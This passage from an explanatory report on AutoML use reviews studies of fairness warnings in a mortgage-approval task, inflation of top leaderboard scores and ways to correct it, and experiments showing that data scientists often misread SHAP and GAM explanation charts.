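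Participants had 10,000 records of American mortgage applications and had to predict which ones lenders approved. They ticked the inputs they wanted from a list that included income, loan amount, race, gender and ethnicity, then chose one of three algorithms and trained a model. They were told to get the highest accuracy and F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) within ten minutes, although the paper gives five minutes where it discusses its limitations.

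All participants saw these two scores after training. Half also received a warning and a chart. The warning that their selection could introduce bias appeared under the list whenever they ticked a sensitive column, but they could continue without responding. The chart appeared after training and showed the model's true positive rate for each demographic group. In this task, the true positive rate is the share of lender-approved applicants whom the model also approves.

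Li and Toxtli-Hernández used the same rates to calculate an equal-opportunity gap for each final model:

$$\text{gap} = \max_{a}\; \max_{i,\,j \in a} \left| \text{TPR}_i - \text{TPR}_j \right|$$

Here $a$ is race, gender or ethnicity, and $i$ and $j$ are two groups within it. Suppose that, among applicants whom lenders approved, a model approves 92% of the men and 88% of the women. The difference for gender is 0.04. If the rates for racial groups range from 80% to 94%, the difference for race is 0.14. The model's gap is the largest of the three differences, so it is 0.14 unless the difference for ethnicity is larger.

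People who received the warning and chart used fewer sensitive inputs and built models with smaller gaps:

| Average per participant | Scores only (17 people) | With warning and chart (17 people) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive inputs, out of 3 | 2.35 | 1.12 | 0.002 |
| Equal-opportunity gap | 0.142 | 0.047 | 0.003 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 72.1 | 68.0 | 0.27 |
| Moral acceptability, out of 7 | 3.60 | 3.05 | 0.09 |

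The first two differences are large and unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the participants who saw only scores were told to maximise performance and were not prompted to consider anything else, so ticking every box was a reasonable response and not necessarily a sign of cognitive bias. The experiment shows that a short reminder can change what people attend to. Li and Toxtli-Hernández do not compare the accuracy of the two groups' models, so it is unclear whether the reminder led to less accurate models.

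They also did not test the warning and the chart separately. Participants could train several models within the time limit, so someone might have dropped race because of the warning or after seeing the chart. The distinction matters to anyone building a tool, because a warning needs only a list of suspicious column names, whereas the chart requires the organisation to hold demographic data and enough cases in each group to calculate a stable rate.

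The study had too few participants to rule out a loss of usability. The data are compatible with anything from a gain of about 3 points to a loss of about 12, and designers would notice a loss that large.

Li and Toxtli-Hernández had expected people in the intervention group to find their models more acceptable for real lending decisions. That group rated its models less acceptable, though the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, people were less comfortable with fairer models when they could see the remaining disparities than with less fair models whose disparities they had never seen. A warning can therefore make people cautious about the better model, and a team that sees the flaws in its own model but not those in an older system could reject an improvement.

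### What remains after a column is gone

Dropping a sensitive column does not remove the information it held, because other columns may correlate with it. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) used loan applications with invented data in which an applicant's university correlated with gender. A model without the gender column could still treat men and women differently by using the university column. Removing sensitive columns can leave disparities unchanged, and in some cases makes them worse.

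The warning in the mortgage experiment responded only to race, gender and ethnicity, so a participant could satisfy it by unticking those three boxes and still keep every variable correlated with them. The gap of 0.047 in the intervention group shows that disparities shrank on this dataset, but it is no reason to expect the same elsewhere. The sensitive columns are still worth keeping for evaluation after they are excluded from the inputs, because nobody can calculate the gap without them.

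The equal-opportunity gap is also limited by the choice of target. The model learned to predict lenders' past approvals, and the gap is measured against those same approvals. If lenders wrongly refused creditworthy applicants from one group, those applicants would not be counted among the people the model should approve. A model could therefore have a gap of zero and still repeat the lenders' discrimination. Changing the inputs would not fix this, so an analyst who wants to predict who would repay needs a different target.

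Commercial tools leave much of this work to the user. The feature inventory in *Designing for Ethical AI*, a doctoral thesis, covers eight products and libraries: DataRobot, Dataiku, RapidMiner, H2O's visual tool, and the code libraries AutoGluon, FLAML, PyCaret and H2O AutoML. None explicitly guided users to columns that stand in for a sensitive one, such as a postcode that reflects race. RapidMiner flagged gender and age as sensitive but did not look for columns correlated with them. DataRobot and Dataiku had by far the most support, including ways to detect bias and compare groups, but users had to choose which groups to protect and then configure the checks. Users of the code libraries mostly had to write such checks themselves.

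A tool can therefore have good fairness features and still produce an unfair model. The thesis reports that, on a hiring dataset with 1,204 rows, the gap in true positive rates between gender groups was 0.280 for DataRobot's model and 0.021 for AutoGluon's, although AutoGluon had almost no fairness features. The test procedure lists no step for configuring DataRobot's fairness settings, so its result is probably what a user would get by uploading the data and pressing start. On another occasion, DataRobot delivered a model with a gap of 0.823 without stopping the user. Results varied widely between datasets and no tool did well on all of them, so these figures don't show that AutoGluon is fairer in general.

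Adding more warnings to these tools might help people choose better inputs, as in the mortgage experiment, or people might learn to dismiss the warnings.

### Settling the target and inputs before the first run

The student experiment suggests that judging relevance before seeing any scores isn't enough to remedy performance bias. Every participant compared 30 pairs of candidates for relevance before choosing a target, and the Baseline group still moved towards high scores. The comparisons covered random pairs and weren't shown again, so participants never had a complete set of their own ratings to compare with the scores. The groups that chose more relevant targets could see a relevance figure while they decided. A team should therefore write down its relevance ratings and keep them next to the results.

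The steps below apply this to the phone company. Only some of them have experimental support.

| Step | At the phone company | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the decision the model will inform and the outcome that matters | Staff can call 500 customers a month and want to reach those who would otherwise leave | Inferred |
| List several targets and ask people who know the work to rate their relevance separately | Call-centre staff rate "cancels within 90 days", "stops using the service" and "phones to complain" | Inferred; comparing candidates first did not prevent drift on its own |
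| Set the lowest acceptable relevance and the performance the decision requires | "Phones to complain" drops out, because many who complain stay | Inferred; students who saw relevance estimates seemed to apply a minimum |
| Record when staff fill in each input, and why the model should have it | The retention discount drops out, because it would inflate the validation score | Inferred |
| Mark sensitive inputs and require a reason for keeping them | Age drops out of the inputs but stays available for comparing groups | Tested in part: a warning and chart together reduced sensitive inputs among non-experts |
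| Try to predict each sensitive column from the remaining inputs | Tariff type turns out to predict age, and the team discusses whether to keep it | Inferred |
| Arrange for the results to show relevance beside the score | Each target's staff rating appears next to its model's sensitivity | Tested with students and a machine estimate, but not with human ratings |

The team should still be able to change the target after the first run. If no acceptable target reaches the performance the decision requires, insisting on the original one would ignore good evidence, and a less relevant target may serve customers better, as in the sepsis example. But people who have seen a high score may find reasons why its target was always relevant. To guard against this, a colleague who has not seen any scores can rate the new target against the written decision, using the same minimum as before. Nobody has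 tested this safeguard on the choice of a target, but it takes little effort and still allows a good replacement.

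## Reading the scores and the ranking of candidate models

After a team chooses the target and inputs, the tool runs its search and returns a leaderboard. The top validation score often overstates how well the model will perform on new data, even when no input leaks information. The model ranks first because its score is high, and part of a high score is usually luck. A reader who takes this score as a first estimate and adjusts from there will therefore often start too high.

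### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a tool trains 100 models that would all be right 80% of the time in real use, and scores each one on its own 500 independent cases. The scores will differ by chance. Their standard error, which is the typical distance between a score and the true value, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

On average, the highest of 100 such scores is about 2.5 standard errors above the true value, so the expected best score is about 0.845.

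Picking the top model does no harm here, because all 100 are equally good, but it is a mistake to expect an accuracy of 0.845 from it. The inflated score can cause overreliance before deployment, when a manager who would have turned down a model with 80% accuracy may approve this one. It can also cause underreliance after deployment, when the team sees an apparent fall of 4.5 points, to 80%, and may withdraw a model that is working as well as it ever did.

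Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, give a short proof that the problem is general. If each score $m_i$ is right on average, then

$$E\left(\max_i m_i\right) \;\geq\; \max_i E(m_i)$$

In words, the expected top score is at least as high as the true performance of the best candidate. The size of the gap depends on the number of candidates, the number of cases, the correlation between the scores and how far the best candidate is really ahead. The table changes the first three in turn, for models with a true accuracy of 0.80:

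| Candidates | Cases | Correlation between scores | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 0 | 0.828 |
| 100 | 500 | 0 | 0.845 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 0.858 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 0 | 0.814 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.832 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.9 | 0.814 |

Correlation matters because AutoML tools normally score all candidates on the same rows. If those rows happen to be easy, all the scores rise together and no candidate gains an advantage. Luck affects the ranking only when candidates don't share it. A correlation of $\rho$ between the scores therefore multiplies the expected inflation by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Shared luck can still make the whole leaderboard a couple of points too high or too low.

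The top score is also less inflated when one model is clearly better than the rest. If one model had a true accuracy of 0.90 and the other 99 had 0.80, the better model would nearly always rank first even without a lucky score, so its score would be about right.

The top score can even be too low. In five-fold cross-validation, the tool trains each candidate on 80% of the data, but it usually trains the final model on all of it, which tends to improve the model. Tsamardinos and colleagues note that nobody can tell in advance whether this effect will be larger than the inflation from picking the highest score, though the inflation is usually larger when there are many candidates and little data.

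### How large the inflation is in practice

The inflation of the top score depends mostly on the amount of data. Tsamardinos and colleagues report that with fewer than 100 cases, it is frequently between 5% and 10% in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (Paraschakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2024) puts the worst cases at 0.2 AUC but cites earlier work in which the inflation was below 1% with 1,000 cases. Analysts should therefore be very suspicious of a top score based on 50 patients, but inflation gives them little reason to distrust one based on 50,000 customers.

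The broadest comparison of tools is now mostly of historical interest. In *A Qualitative, Quantitative and User-based Methodology of Automated Machine Learning Systems Evaluation*, Xanthopoulos (2020) gave five AutoML systems an hour on each of 200 datasets. Each system received half of the rows and estimated how well its final model would perform, and he then scored the model on the other half. The table shows the average of the estimate minus the actual score, so a positive number means that the system overestimated its model's performance. For regression, the measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation that the model explains.

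| System | Classification (AUC) | Classification, held-out AUC of 0.9 or less | Regression ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-sklearn | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| TPOT | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| GAMA | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| H2O AutoML | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| JADBio | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

Four of the five tools overestimated their performance on average. The middle column slightly exaggerates the problem, because choosing datasets with low held-out scores includes some whose scores were low by chance. JADBio, the exception, corrects its scores using a method that Tsamardinos and colleagues developed. Tsamardinos supervised the thesis and is affiliated with the company that sells JADBio, so an independent replication would be useful. JADBio also completed only 78 of the 100 regression datasets.

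Xanthopoulos advises users not to trust the estimates of any of these systems except JADBio. That seems too broad, since the overestimates from Auto-sklearn, TPOT and GAMA shrank as datasets grew. Distrusting the models themselves would also be a mistake. Auto-sklearn had the most inflated scores, but its classification models did about as well on the held-out rows as JADBio's.

### Newer measurements

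Noise can also lead the tool to choose a worse model, which is a separate problem from the inflated score. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this overtuning. During a search, the tool replaces its current leader whenever it finds a candidate with a better validation score. Overtuning is the true error of the final leader minus the lowest true error of any leader in the search. To compare datasets, they divide this by the largest true improvement over the first setting tried. Suppose the first setting has an error of 0.25, a later leader reaches 0.20 and the final leader has 0.21. The overtuning is 0.01 and the largest improvement was 0.05, so the relative overtuning is 0.2. A value above 1 means that the final choice is worse than the first one.

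Schneider and colleagues applied this measure to published tuning runs from seven earlier studies. About 60% of the runs had no overtuning, and in about 10% the search ended with a worse setting than it began with. One study had almost no overtuning, while two others had some in over half their runs. These percentages exclude the roughly 38.5% of runs in which tuning hardly improved test performance at any point, and some of those may also have ended worse than they began. The searches were also simpler than full AutoML, since they tried settings at random or from a fixed grid.

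Schneider and colleagues also summarise two studies of the gap between validation and test scores. Fabris and Freitas (2019) found that gaps in Auto-sklearn were common on datasets of up to 1,000 rows, but they found no relationship with the length of the search. Schröder and others (2025), using 64 datasets, found larger gaps after longer searches when the tool used earlier scores to decide what to try next. Ten-fold cross-validation gave smaller gaps than a single held-out set.

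Inflated scores can also mislead people who are choosing between AutoML tools. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) investigated a benchmark result for their own small tool, Orcetra. With a limit of 60 seconds per dataset, Orcetra had won on 57.1% of 513 datasets, compared with 21.6% for AutoGluon and 10.9% for FLAML. But it had scored every candidate model on the test rows and reported the best result, whereas the other tools used those rows only once. Orcetra had also taken a median of 120 seconds per dataset, because nothing stopped a model that was still training when time ran out.

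Zhang and Zhao fixed both faults and repeated the comparison on 143 of the datasets. Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and its remaining leads over the two rivals could easily be due to chance. Choosing the winner on test rows explained less of this drop than the paper's title suggests. In a check on 104 datasets that changed only the selection rule, that choice accounted for 4.8 percentage points, and they attribute most of the rest to unequal computing time.

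The same check shows how much correlation reduces the inflation. A formula that ignores correlation put the inflation at up to 1.30 percentage points of accuracy, but the measured average was 0.27. The inflation was zero on two thirds of the classification datasets, because the same model scored best on both the validation rows and the test rows, and the largest value was 3.25 points. A small average can still change which system wins, since Orcetra's median lead in the original classification results was only 0.10 points. The paper is a preprint with several charts still missing, so its numbers may change.

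The original result had also looked very strong by the usual statistical test, with a p-value of about $10^{-45}$ against FLAML. This test checks whether one tool wins more often than expected by chance, so a tool with an unfair advantage on every dataset will pass it easily.

### Correcting the score

The simplest correction is to set aside some rows before the search and use them only to score the model that wins. In the example of 100 equal models, the expected score on 500 untouched cases is 0.80, the correct value. That score is still uncertain by about 3.5 points either way, and the rows set aside can't help to train or choose the model. Losing them matters little in a large dataset but is a serious problem in one with a few hundred rows.

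Nested cross-validation uses every row for both searching and scoring, at different times. With five folds, the tool sets aside one fifth of the data, runs the complete search on the rest, and scores the winner on the part it set aside. It repeats this for each fifth and averages the scores. The average describes the search procedure as a whole, because each round may produce a different winner. The tool then runs the search once more on all the data to produce the final model. For $K$ folds and $C$ candidates, Tsamardinos and colleagues count $K^2C + K + 1$ training runs, including those for the final model. With 200 candidates and five folds, that is 5,006 runs, compared with 1,001 for ordinary cross-validation.

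Their own method, bootstrap bias correction, avoids the extra training. It repeats only the step that causes the bias, which is picking the winner:

1. During ordinary cross-validation, save each candidate's prediction for every case while that case is held out. This gives a table with a row for each case and a column for each candidate.
2. Draw rows from the table at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. The draw will contain about 63% of the cases, some of them more than once.
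3. Find the candidate that scores best on the drawn rows.
4. Score that candidate on the cases that were not in the draw.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several hundred times. The average of the scores from step 4 is the corrected estimate, and the middle 95% of them gives a confidence interval.

The cases in step 4 weren't used to choose the winner, so its luck in step 3 doesn't affect its score there. The final model stays the same and only its reported score changes. Paraschakis and colleagues compared nine ways of calculating such intervals, on simulated data and on real datasets with 50 or 500 training cases. This method and a faster variant performed best. Three of the four authors worked for JADBio's developer, though they published their code. According to Xanthopoulos, the method works only when the list of candidates is fixed in advance, and many AutoML tools use early results to decide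 what to try next.

These corrections fix the score but don't prevent overtuning. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) describes overtuning as an open problem. One suggestion is to split the data differently for each candidate. In a study of 118 datasets that Schneider and colleagues cite, this improved the chosen models, but setting aside extra rows just to choose the winner made them worse.

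None of the three corrections would have helped the phone company with its leaking discount field. The field was in every row, including any the company might have set aside, so the model would also have scored about 0.91 on an untouched test set.

### First impressions and sequences

People can only use a corrected score if they find it. Xanthopoulos asked 19 people, most of them new to machine learning, to complete an analysis in three commercial tools and report the model's validation performance. All 19 reported the right number for H2O's Driverless AI and 12 did for BigML, but only three did for JADBio, although its estimates were the most accurate in his other tests. He also reviewed seven commercial services in December 2019 and found that three gave no standard deviation or confidence interval. The products have changed since then.

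Two experiments on anchoring are relevant to how people read a list of models, although neither used AutoML. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) studied first impressions of a tool that searched 30 cooking videos for actions and objects. They analysed the answers of 110 university students, who had to decide whether kitchen staff were following nine rules. Four rules involved things the tool recognised well, four involved things it recognised badly, and one was an attention check. Roughly half the students saw the tool's strengths first, and the others saw its weaknesses first. About half of each group also saw explanations of the tool's results.

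Students who saw the tool's strengths first gave more wrong answers overall, seemingly because they came to rely on it too much. The order accounted for about 6% of the variation in errors, and the explanations had no significant effect on errors. Students who saw the weaknesses first underestimated how well the tool recognised what it was good at, and were less confident in those estimates.

The first conclusion is less certain than the second. Everyone worked through the rules in order, so students who saw the tool's strengths first reached the difficult rules last, when they may have been tired or in a hurry. Nourani and colleagues counted wrong answers but did not report how many came from following a wrong result. The students also used a single tool and never chose between models. The closest parallel in AutoML is a team's first few projects with a new product, when an easy dataset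 could make them trust the product too much and a messy one could discourage them from using it.

In *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022) studied how people's recent decisions affect their next one, using 26,174 decisions by 117 reviewers on graduate programme applications. The longer it had been since a reviewer last accepted someone, the less likely they were to accept the next applicant (a correlation of −0.25). Echterhoff and colleagues treat this correlation as a measure of anchoring, but strict reviewers would produce it without anchoring, because they accept few applicants and so have long runs of rejections. Reviewers could also choose the order in which they read the files.

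The second part of the study varied the order in which ninety online workers read product reviews. They read the reviews one at a time and said whether each product interested them. When an algorithm chose the next review to counteract anchoring, their answers agreed with the original reviewers' ratings about 7% more often than under a random order. Alternating strong and weak reviews raised agreement by about 3%. Disagreement is not always an error in this task, since a person may have no interest in a book that someone else loved.

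Unlike a queue of applications, a leaderboard shows all the candidates together. The study is more relevant to an analyst who opens the candidates one by one from the top. The fifth model might then look worse than it would on its own, but neither experiment tested this.

A team could test whether analysts favor the model listed first. It would take five candidates whose scores are too close to separate, round the scores so that they look the same, and shuffle the order for each analyst. It would also have to tell the analysts that the order is random, because otherwise choosing the first model is a sensible response to a ranking. If position has no influence, whichever model is listed first should get about 20% of the choices, so a 40% share over many choices would show that position affects the decision. Rounding might also reduce anchoring in ordinary use, since precise predictions moved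 people's ratings further than coarse ones in the joke experiment.

### Comparing the top candidates

The gap between two models is easier to measure than either score, because both models face the same rows. Suppose two candidates at the phone company are right on 1,560 and 1,550 of 2,000 validation cases, or 78.0% and 77.5%. They give the same answer in 1,900 cases, which therefore say nothing about which model is better. In the other 100, the first is right 55 times and the second 45 times. With $a = 55$, $b = 45$ and $n = 2{,}000$, the difference and its standard error are

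$$\frac{a-b}{n} = 0.005, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a + b - \frac{(a-b)^2}{n}} \approx 0.005$$

The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two scores runs from about −0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, so we can't tell from these data which model is better. Treating the two scores as independent would make the interval more than twice as wide, and someone who did this with other candidates might miss a real difference.

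The procedure below builds on this comparison. Its steps about scores follow from the statistics above, but the advice in step 4 about order and rounding is an untested inference from the anchoring experiments.

1. Before the search, set aside test rows, taking the most recent ones if the records have dates. With only a few hundred rows, plan for nested cross-validation or the bootstrap correction instead. Write down the lowest acceptable score and anything else that matters, such as speed or how easily staff can explain the model.
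2. After the search, work out the standard error of the top score and multiply it by 1.5 for 10 candidates, 2.5 for 100 or 3.2 for 1,000. This gives a rough upper limit for the expected inflation. If subtracting it would still leave the score well above the minimum, inflation is not a reason to reject the model.
3. Compare the leader with each close rival on the same rows, as in the example. Treat them as tied if the interval includes zero. The leader came first on these very rows, so the comparison flatters it, and doubtful cases should count as ties.
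4. Look at the tied models in random order with rounded scores, and choose between them for the reasons written down in step 1. If those reasons don't separate them, take the leader.
5. Score the chosen model on the test rows, and compare the result with the minimum from step 1. A drop from the leaderboard score is normal and doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong.
6. If the model fails, the team can try a second one on the same test rows, provided that it reports having done so. Taking the better of two scores inflates the result by at most about 0.6 standard errors on average, or 0.01 with 500 rows at 80% accuracy. Trying dozens of models on those rows would turn the test set into another validation set.

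## Inspecting a model with explanation tools

A chart of what the model relies on might expose the phone company's leaking discount field, which a test set can't do. Explanation tools draw such charts for almost any model. In three studies, researchers watched or tested data scientists using these tools on models the researchers had built. In a fourth, researchers gave online workers forecasts from an AutoML tool. Some data scientists in all three of the first studies took the charts at face value, and in two of those studies others dismissed charts that could have helped.

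### What the charts show

Some models are simple enough to draw. A generalised additive model, or GAM, adds up one contribution from each column:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that a customer leaves, $b$ is a constant, and each $f_j$ is a curve that depends on a single column. An analyst can plot the curve for the monthly charge and see how much each charge raises or lowers the prediction.

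A blend of several models has no such curves, so analysts explain it after training. SHAP, a popular Python package, does this for one prediction at a time. It replaces some of the inputs with typical values, records how the prediction changes, and repeats this with other combinations until it can give each column a share of the credit. A feature-importance chart then ranks the columns by the average size of their contributions, whether these raise or lower the prediction:

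$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\phi_{ij}\right|$$

where $\phi_{ij}$ is the contribution of column $j$ to the prediction for customer $i$.

Suppose the phone company draws this chart for two different tables of data, both with a leak:

| Column | Importance, first table | Importance, second table |
|---|---|---|
| Retention discount | 2.4 | Not in the table |
| Contract length | 0.4 | 0.7 |
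| Support calls | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Monthly charge | 0.3 | 0.5 |

In the first table, the discount field is six times as important as the next column. An analyst who finds this odd can ask the call centre when staff fill in the field, and so discover the leak. The second table has no discount field, but its count of support calls runs up to the day of the export, so it includes the call in which a customer cancels. The chart for this table looks fine because people expect unhappy customers to call more often. It shows that the model uses the count, but not which calls the count includes.

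### Eleven data scientists and a faulty dataset

Weerts and colleagues based part of their warning about automation bias on *Interpreting Interpretability*, a 2020 study of these tools. In it, Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a trained model, a short tutorial, and charts from either a GAM or SHAP. The model used American census data from 1994 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers built in six problems that other data scientists had described from their own work, and asked a question about each. They counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding the problem.

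| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| Age replaced with the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Federal employees listed under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included as two columns, which splits its importance between them | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 used to predict present-day incomes | 10 of 11 |
| Too few wrong predictions (20) to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

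The first four are faults in the data, and participants found them on only 11 of 44 opportunities. They did much better on the last two, which they could recognise from general experience without reading a chart closely.

The age fault is a leak. It imitates a common way of filling gaps in a column, but the researchers applied it only to high earners, so an age of exactly 38 became a sign of high income. One participant saw the resulting spike in the charts and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a separate statistical test, found the same pattern and concluded, "All's good!" But the test used the same altered data, so it could only confirm that the pattern was there.

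Several participants trusted the tools because they were popular, but one complained that the GAM charts came with no interpretation, and another lost faith in SHAP after failing to work out how it calculated its scores. On average, the 11 participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Nobody worked without charts, so the study can't show whether the charts made the faults easier or harder to find.

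### Charts with the wrong labels

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the column names so that the least important columns appeared most important.

People who saw the rearranged charts had less confidence that the model was reasonable, but they were about as willing as the others to call it ready for deployment. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as more ready than not, and few wrote that they were suspicious of the data, the model or the tool. One person with a rearranged chart explained that a college education, full-time private work, marriage and being white indicated a high income, which "makes actual sense". Each of these is a believable sign of a high income, so the same explanation would have fit almost any ranking of the columns.

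At most 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the score meant on any of the three chart types. People with more experience read the charts more accurately and gave lower deployment ratings.

These ratings had no consequences, and participants couldn't explore the data themselves, so a real team would have more reason to look for problems and a better chance of finding them. The rearranged labels affected only the charts, so someone who thought the chart was broken could still have approved the model because it was about 90% accurate.

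### Less time and fewer correct answers

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) added the missing comparison group. The study preregistered its hypotheses and analysis and tested 119 practitioners, who had worked with machine learning for a little over three years on average. Each participant had a notebook with a trained model and a version of the same census data, and answered five multiple-choice questions, including which column to remove and why the model had misclassified someone.

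The control group had no ready-made charts but could write their own code or click on hints. Two groups saw fixed charts from a GAM or SHAP. Two others used interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool, which let people filter the data and see how changing an input affects a prediction.

| Group average | Control | GAM charts | SHAP charts | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |
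|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the five questions | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Correct answers | 59% | 44% | 42% | 41% | 42% |
| Mental effort, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Hints used, out of 5 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

People with explanation tools spent about a fifth as long on the questions as the control group, and their accuracy was 15 to 18 percentage points lower. The paper summarises this as 17% lower accuracy, but the drop is more than a quarter of the control group's score. The researchers had expected the interactive tools to slow people down and make them think. These tools took more effort to use than the fixed charts but did not lead to better answers.

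### Stopping at a good enough answer

Kaur and colleagues explain the result through bounded rationality, the idea that people make decisions with limited time, information and mental capacity. People therefore often "satisfice", or accept the first answer that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one.

The paper illustrates this with a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The model predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger survived, and the analyst has to say what change would reverse the prediction. Lowering the fare from about $53 to $10 would reverse it. Raising the age to 70 would not reverse it for someone in first class, but it also seems plausible because older passengers were less likely to survive. An analyst who stops at the first plausible answer could choose either.

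The experiment gives this account some support. When people with tools chose a believable but wrong answer, it was mostly the one that stood out on the chart. But the groups with tools scored only 41% to 44%, and random guessing would have scored 40% because two of the five options for each question counted as correct. The researchers classed three of the five options as plausible, and people with tools chose one of those three 60% of the time, the same rate as guessing. They avoided the plainly wrong option slightly more often than chance. Some may have settled for a good enough answer while others hardly tried, especially as everyone received the same $25 gift card however well they did.

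The design also made the tools look worse in some ways. The researchers wrote some of the wrong answers to match what a quick look at the charts would suggest, so these answers were more tempting to people who had the charts. For one question, the tool groups were shown a chart explaining a single prediction, while the control group saw it only if they clicked on the hint. The control group may have spent much of its extra time writing code and reading documentation.

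The control group also had access to explanations, but had to find or produce them. The experiment therefore compares ready-made charts with explanations that take some work, and it suggests that the work helped people understand the model. It doesn't show that removing the charts from an AutoML product would make its users more careful. The control group had to answer questions about the model, whereas an analyst without charts might deploy it without inspecting it.

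### Experts who doubted and novices who believed

In the 2024 experiment, more experienced participants were slightly less likely to choose the wrong answer that stood out on the chart, but no less likely to satisfice overall. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) compared experts and novices more closely in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists think aloud while exploring the Titanic data with SHAP, then asked them ten questions about the model and interviewed them. They classified participants as experts or novices using a test of AI knowledge and checked the result in an interview.

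The experts began by asking what the data were for and forming hypotheses. They used SHAP mainly to check those hypotheses. Many distrusted it because they couldn't see how it calculated its values, and wrote their own code instead. Several blamed SHAP for oddities that came from the data or the model, and only two recognised that the charts had helped to reveal a problem. The novices studied every chart closely and assumed that SHAP described the model correctly, often without checking it against the data.

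Novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and experts 74.2%. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with novices scoring anywhere from about 8 points lower to 21 points higher than experts. Naqvi and colleagues conclude from observation and interviews that novices overused SHAP and experts underused it, but they didn't measure how often novices followed a misleading chart or experts rejected an informative one.

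Both groups scored far higher than the SHAP group in the 2024 experiment, which scored 42%. The questions and data were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable. These participants also spent over an hour in a supervised session, and their scores suggest that people can learn a good deal from such charts if they take the time.

Recruitment may be another reason for the gap. Naqvi and colleagues first advertised on Reddit and LinkedIn and received 400 responses with high test scores. Interviews revealed that most of these respondents knew much less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study, so the researchers recruited again through more trusted networks. The 2024 experiment also recruited participants through social media and relied on their own ratings of their experience, so some may not have been the practitioners they claimed to be.

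### A trial of explanations for AutoML forecasts

*Should a machine be trusted?* (Jenytin, 2021), a master's thesis at Aalto University, reports a randomised trial with an AutoML tool. The 258 participants, who were paid online workers, saw four weeks of hospital data from an American state during the COVID-19 pandemic and predicted whether intensive-care bed use would exceed a given level in the next seven days. They then saw the tool's forecast and could change their answer. Each person did this ten times.

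The control group saw only the forecast. A second group also saw SHAP values for the data behind it, and a third saw what the tool would have forecast for the previous four weeks, alongside the actual outcomes. The fourth saw a counterfactual, a small change to the data that would have reversed the forecast.

| Group | Stated trust, out of 5 (adjusted) | Switched to the tool's answer after disagreeing |
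|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 4.00 | 62% |
| With SHAP values | 3.93 | 50% |
| With past forecasts | 4.05 | 60% |
| With a counterfactual | 4.19 | 57% |

The differences in stated trust were statistically significant but small, and trust was slightly lower with SHAP values than with no explanation. People in all three groups with explanations switched less often than people with no explanation, but this could be due to chance.

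A lower switching rate would not necessarily have been bad. The tool was right in only six of the ten cases, and participants' own answers, before and after seeing the forecast, were also right about 60% of the time. When the two disagreed, neither was much more likely to be correct. The switching rate also counts switches to right and wrong forecasts together. The control group's trust of 4 out of 5 may be more worrying, since the tool was wrong in four of the ten cases.

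The trial's conditions were probably more favorable to the explanations than ordinary use would be. Jenytin chose six of the ten cases because all three explanations worked reasonably well on them, and put the two best cases first and last. One of the thesis advisers worked for MindsDB, whose software made the forecasts. Participants judged individual forecasts and never had to decide whether the model was fit to use, so the trial provides little evidence about how AutoML users inspect a model.

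### When a chart makes checking cheap

The case for explanations is that people will check a model if checking is easy enough. Kaur and colleagues cite maze experiments by Vasconcelos and others, in which people overrelied less when checking was worth the effort.

The 2020 survey also suggests that chart design matters. People read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts and with less mental effort. Those with GAM charts were also more sceptical of the model when the labels were wrong. In the 2024 experiment, however, the GAM group scored only two points higher than the SHAP group, so an easy-to-read chart doesn't guarantee that people will understand the model.

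A chart is most useful when it leads to a quick check outside the chart. For example, an analyst who sees the spike at 38 can count the high earners aged 37, 38 and 39 in the data within a minute. One survey participant with only two months' experience of machine learning noticed the spike and worried about it. The miscounted support calls are harder to catch, because nothing in the chart looks wrong and checking them requires knowing how someone built the table.

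### Writing down expectations first

One of the 11 data scientists in the 2020 study said it is hard to judge a tool's output without a hypothesis. An analyst who wrote down their expectations first would have something to compare with the chart, and would find it harder to decide afterwards that an odd result had been obvious all along. None of these studies tested whether writing down expectations helps. The closest evidence is that the experts observed by Naqvi and colleagues formed hypotheses early but did not clearly do better than the novices.

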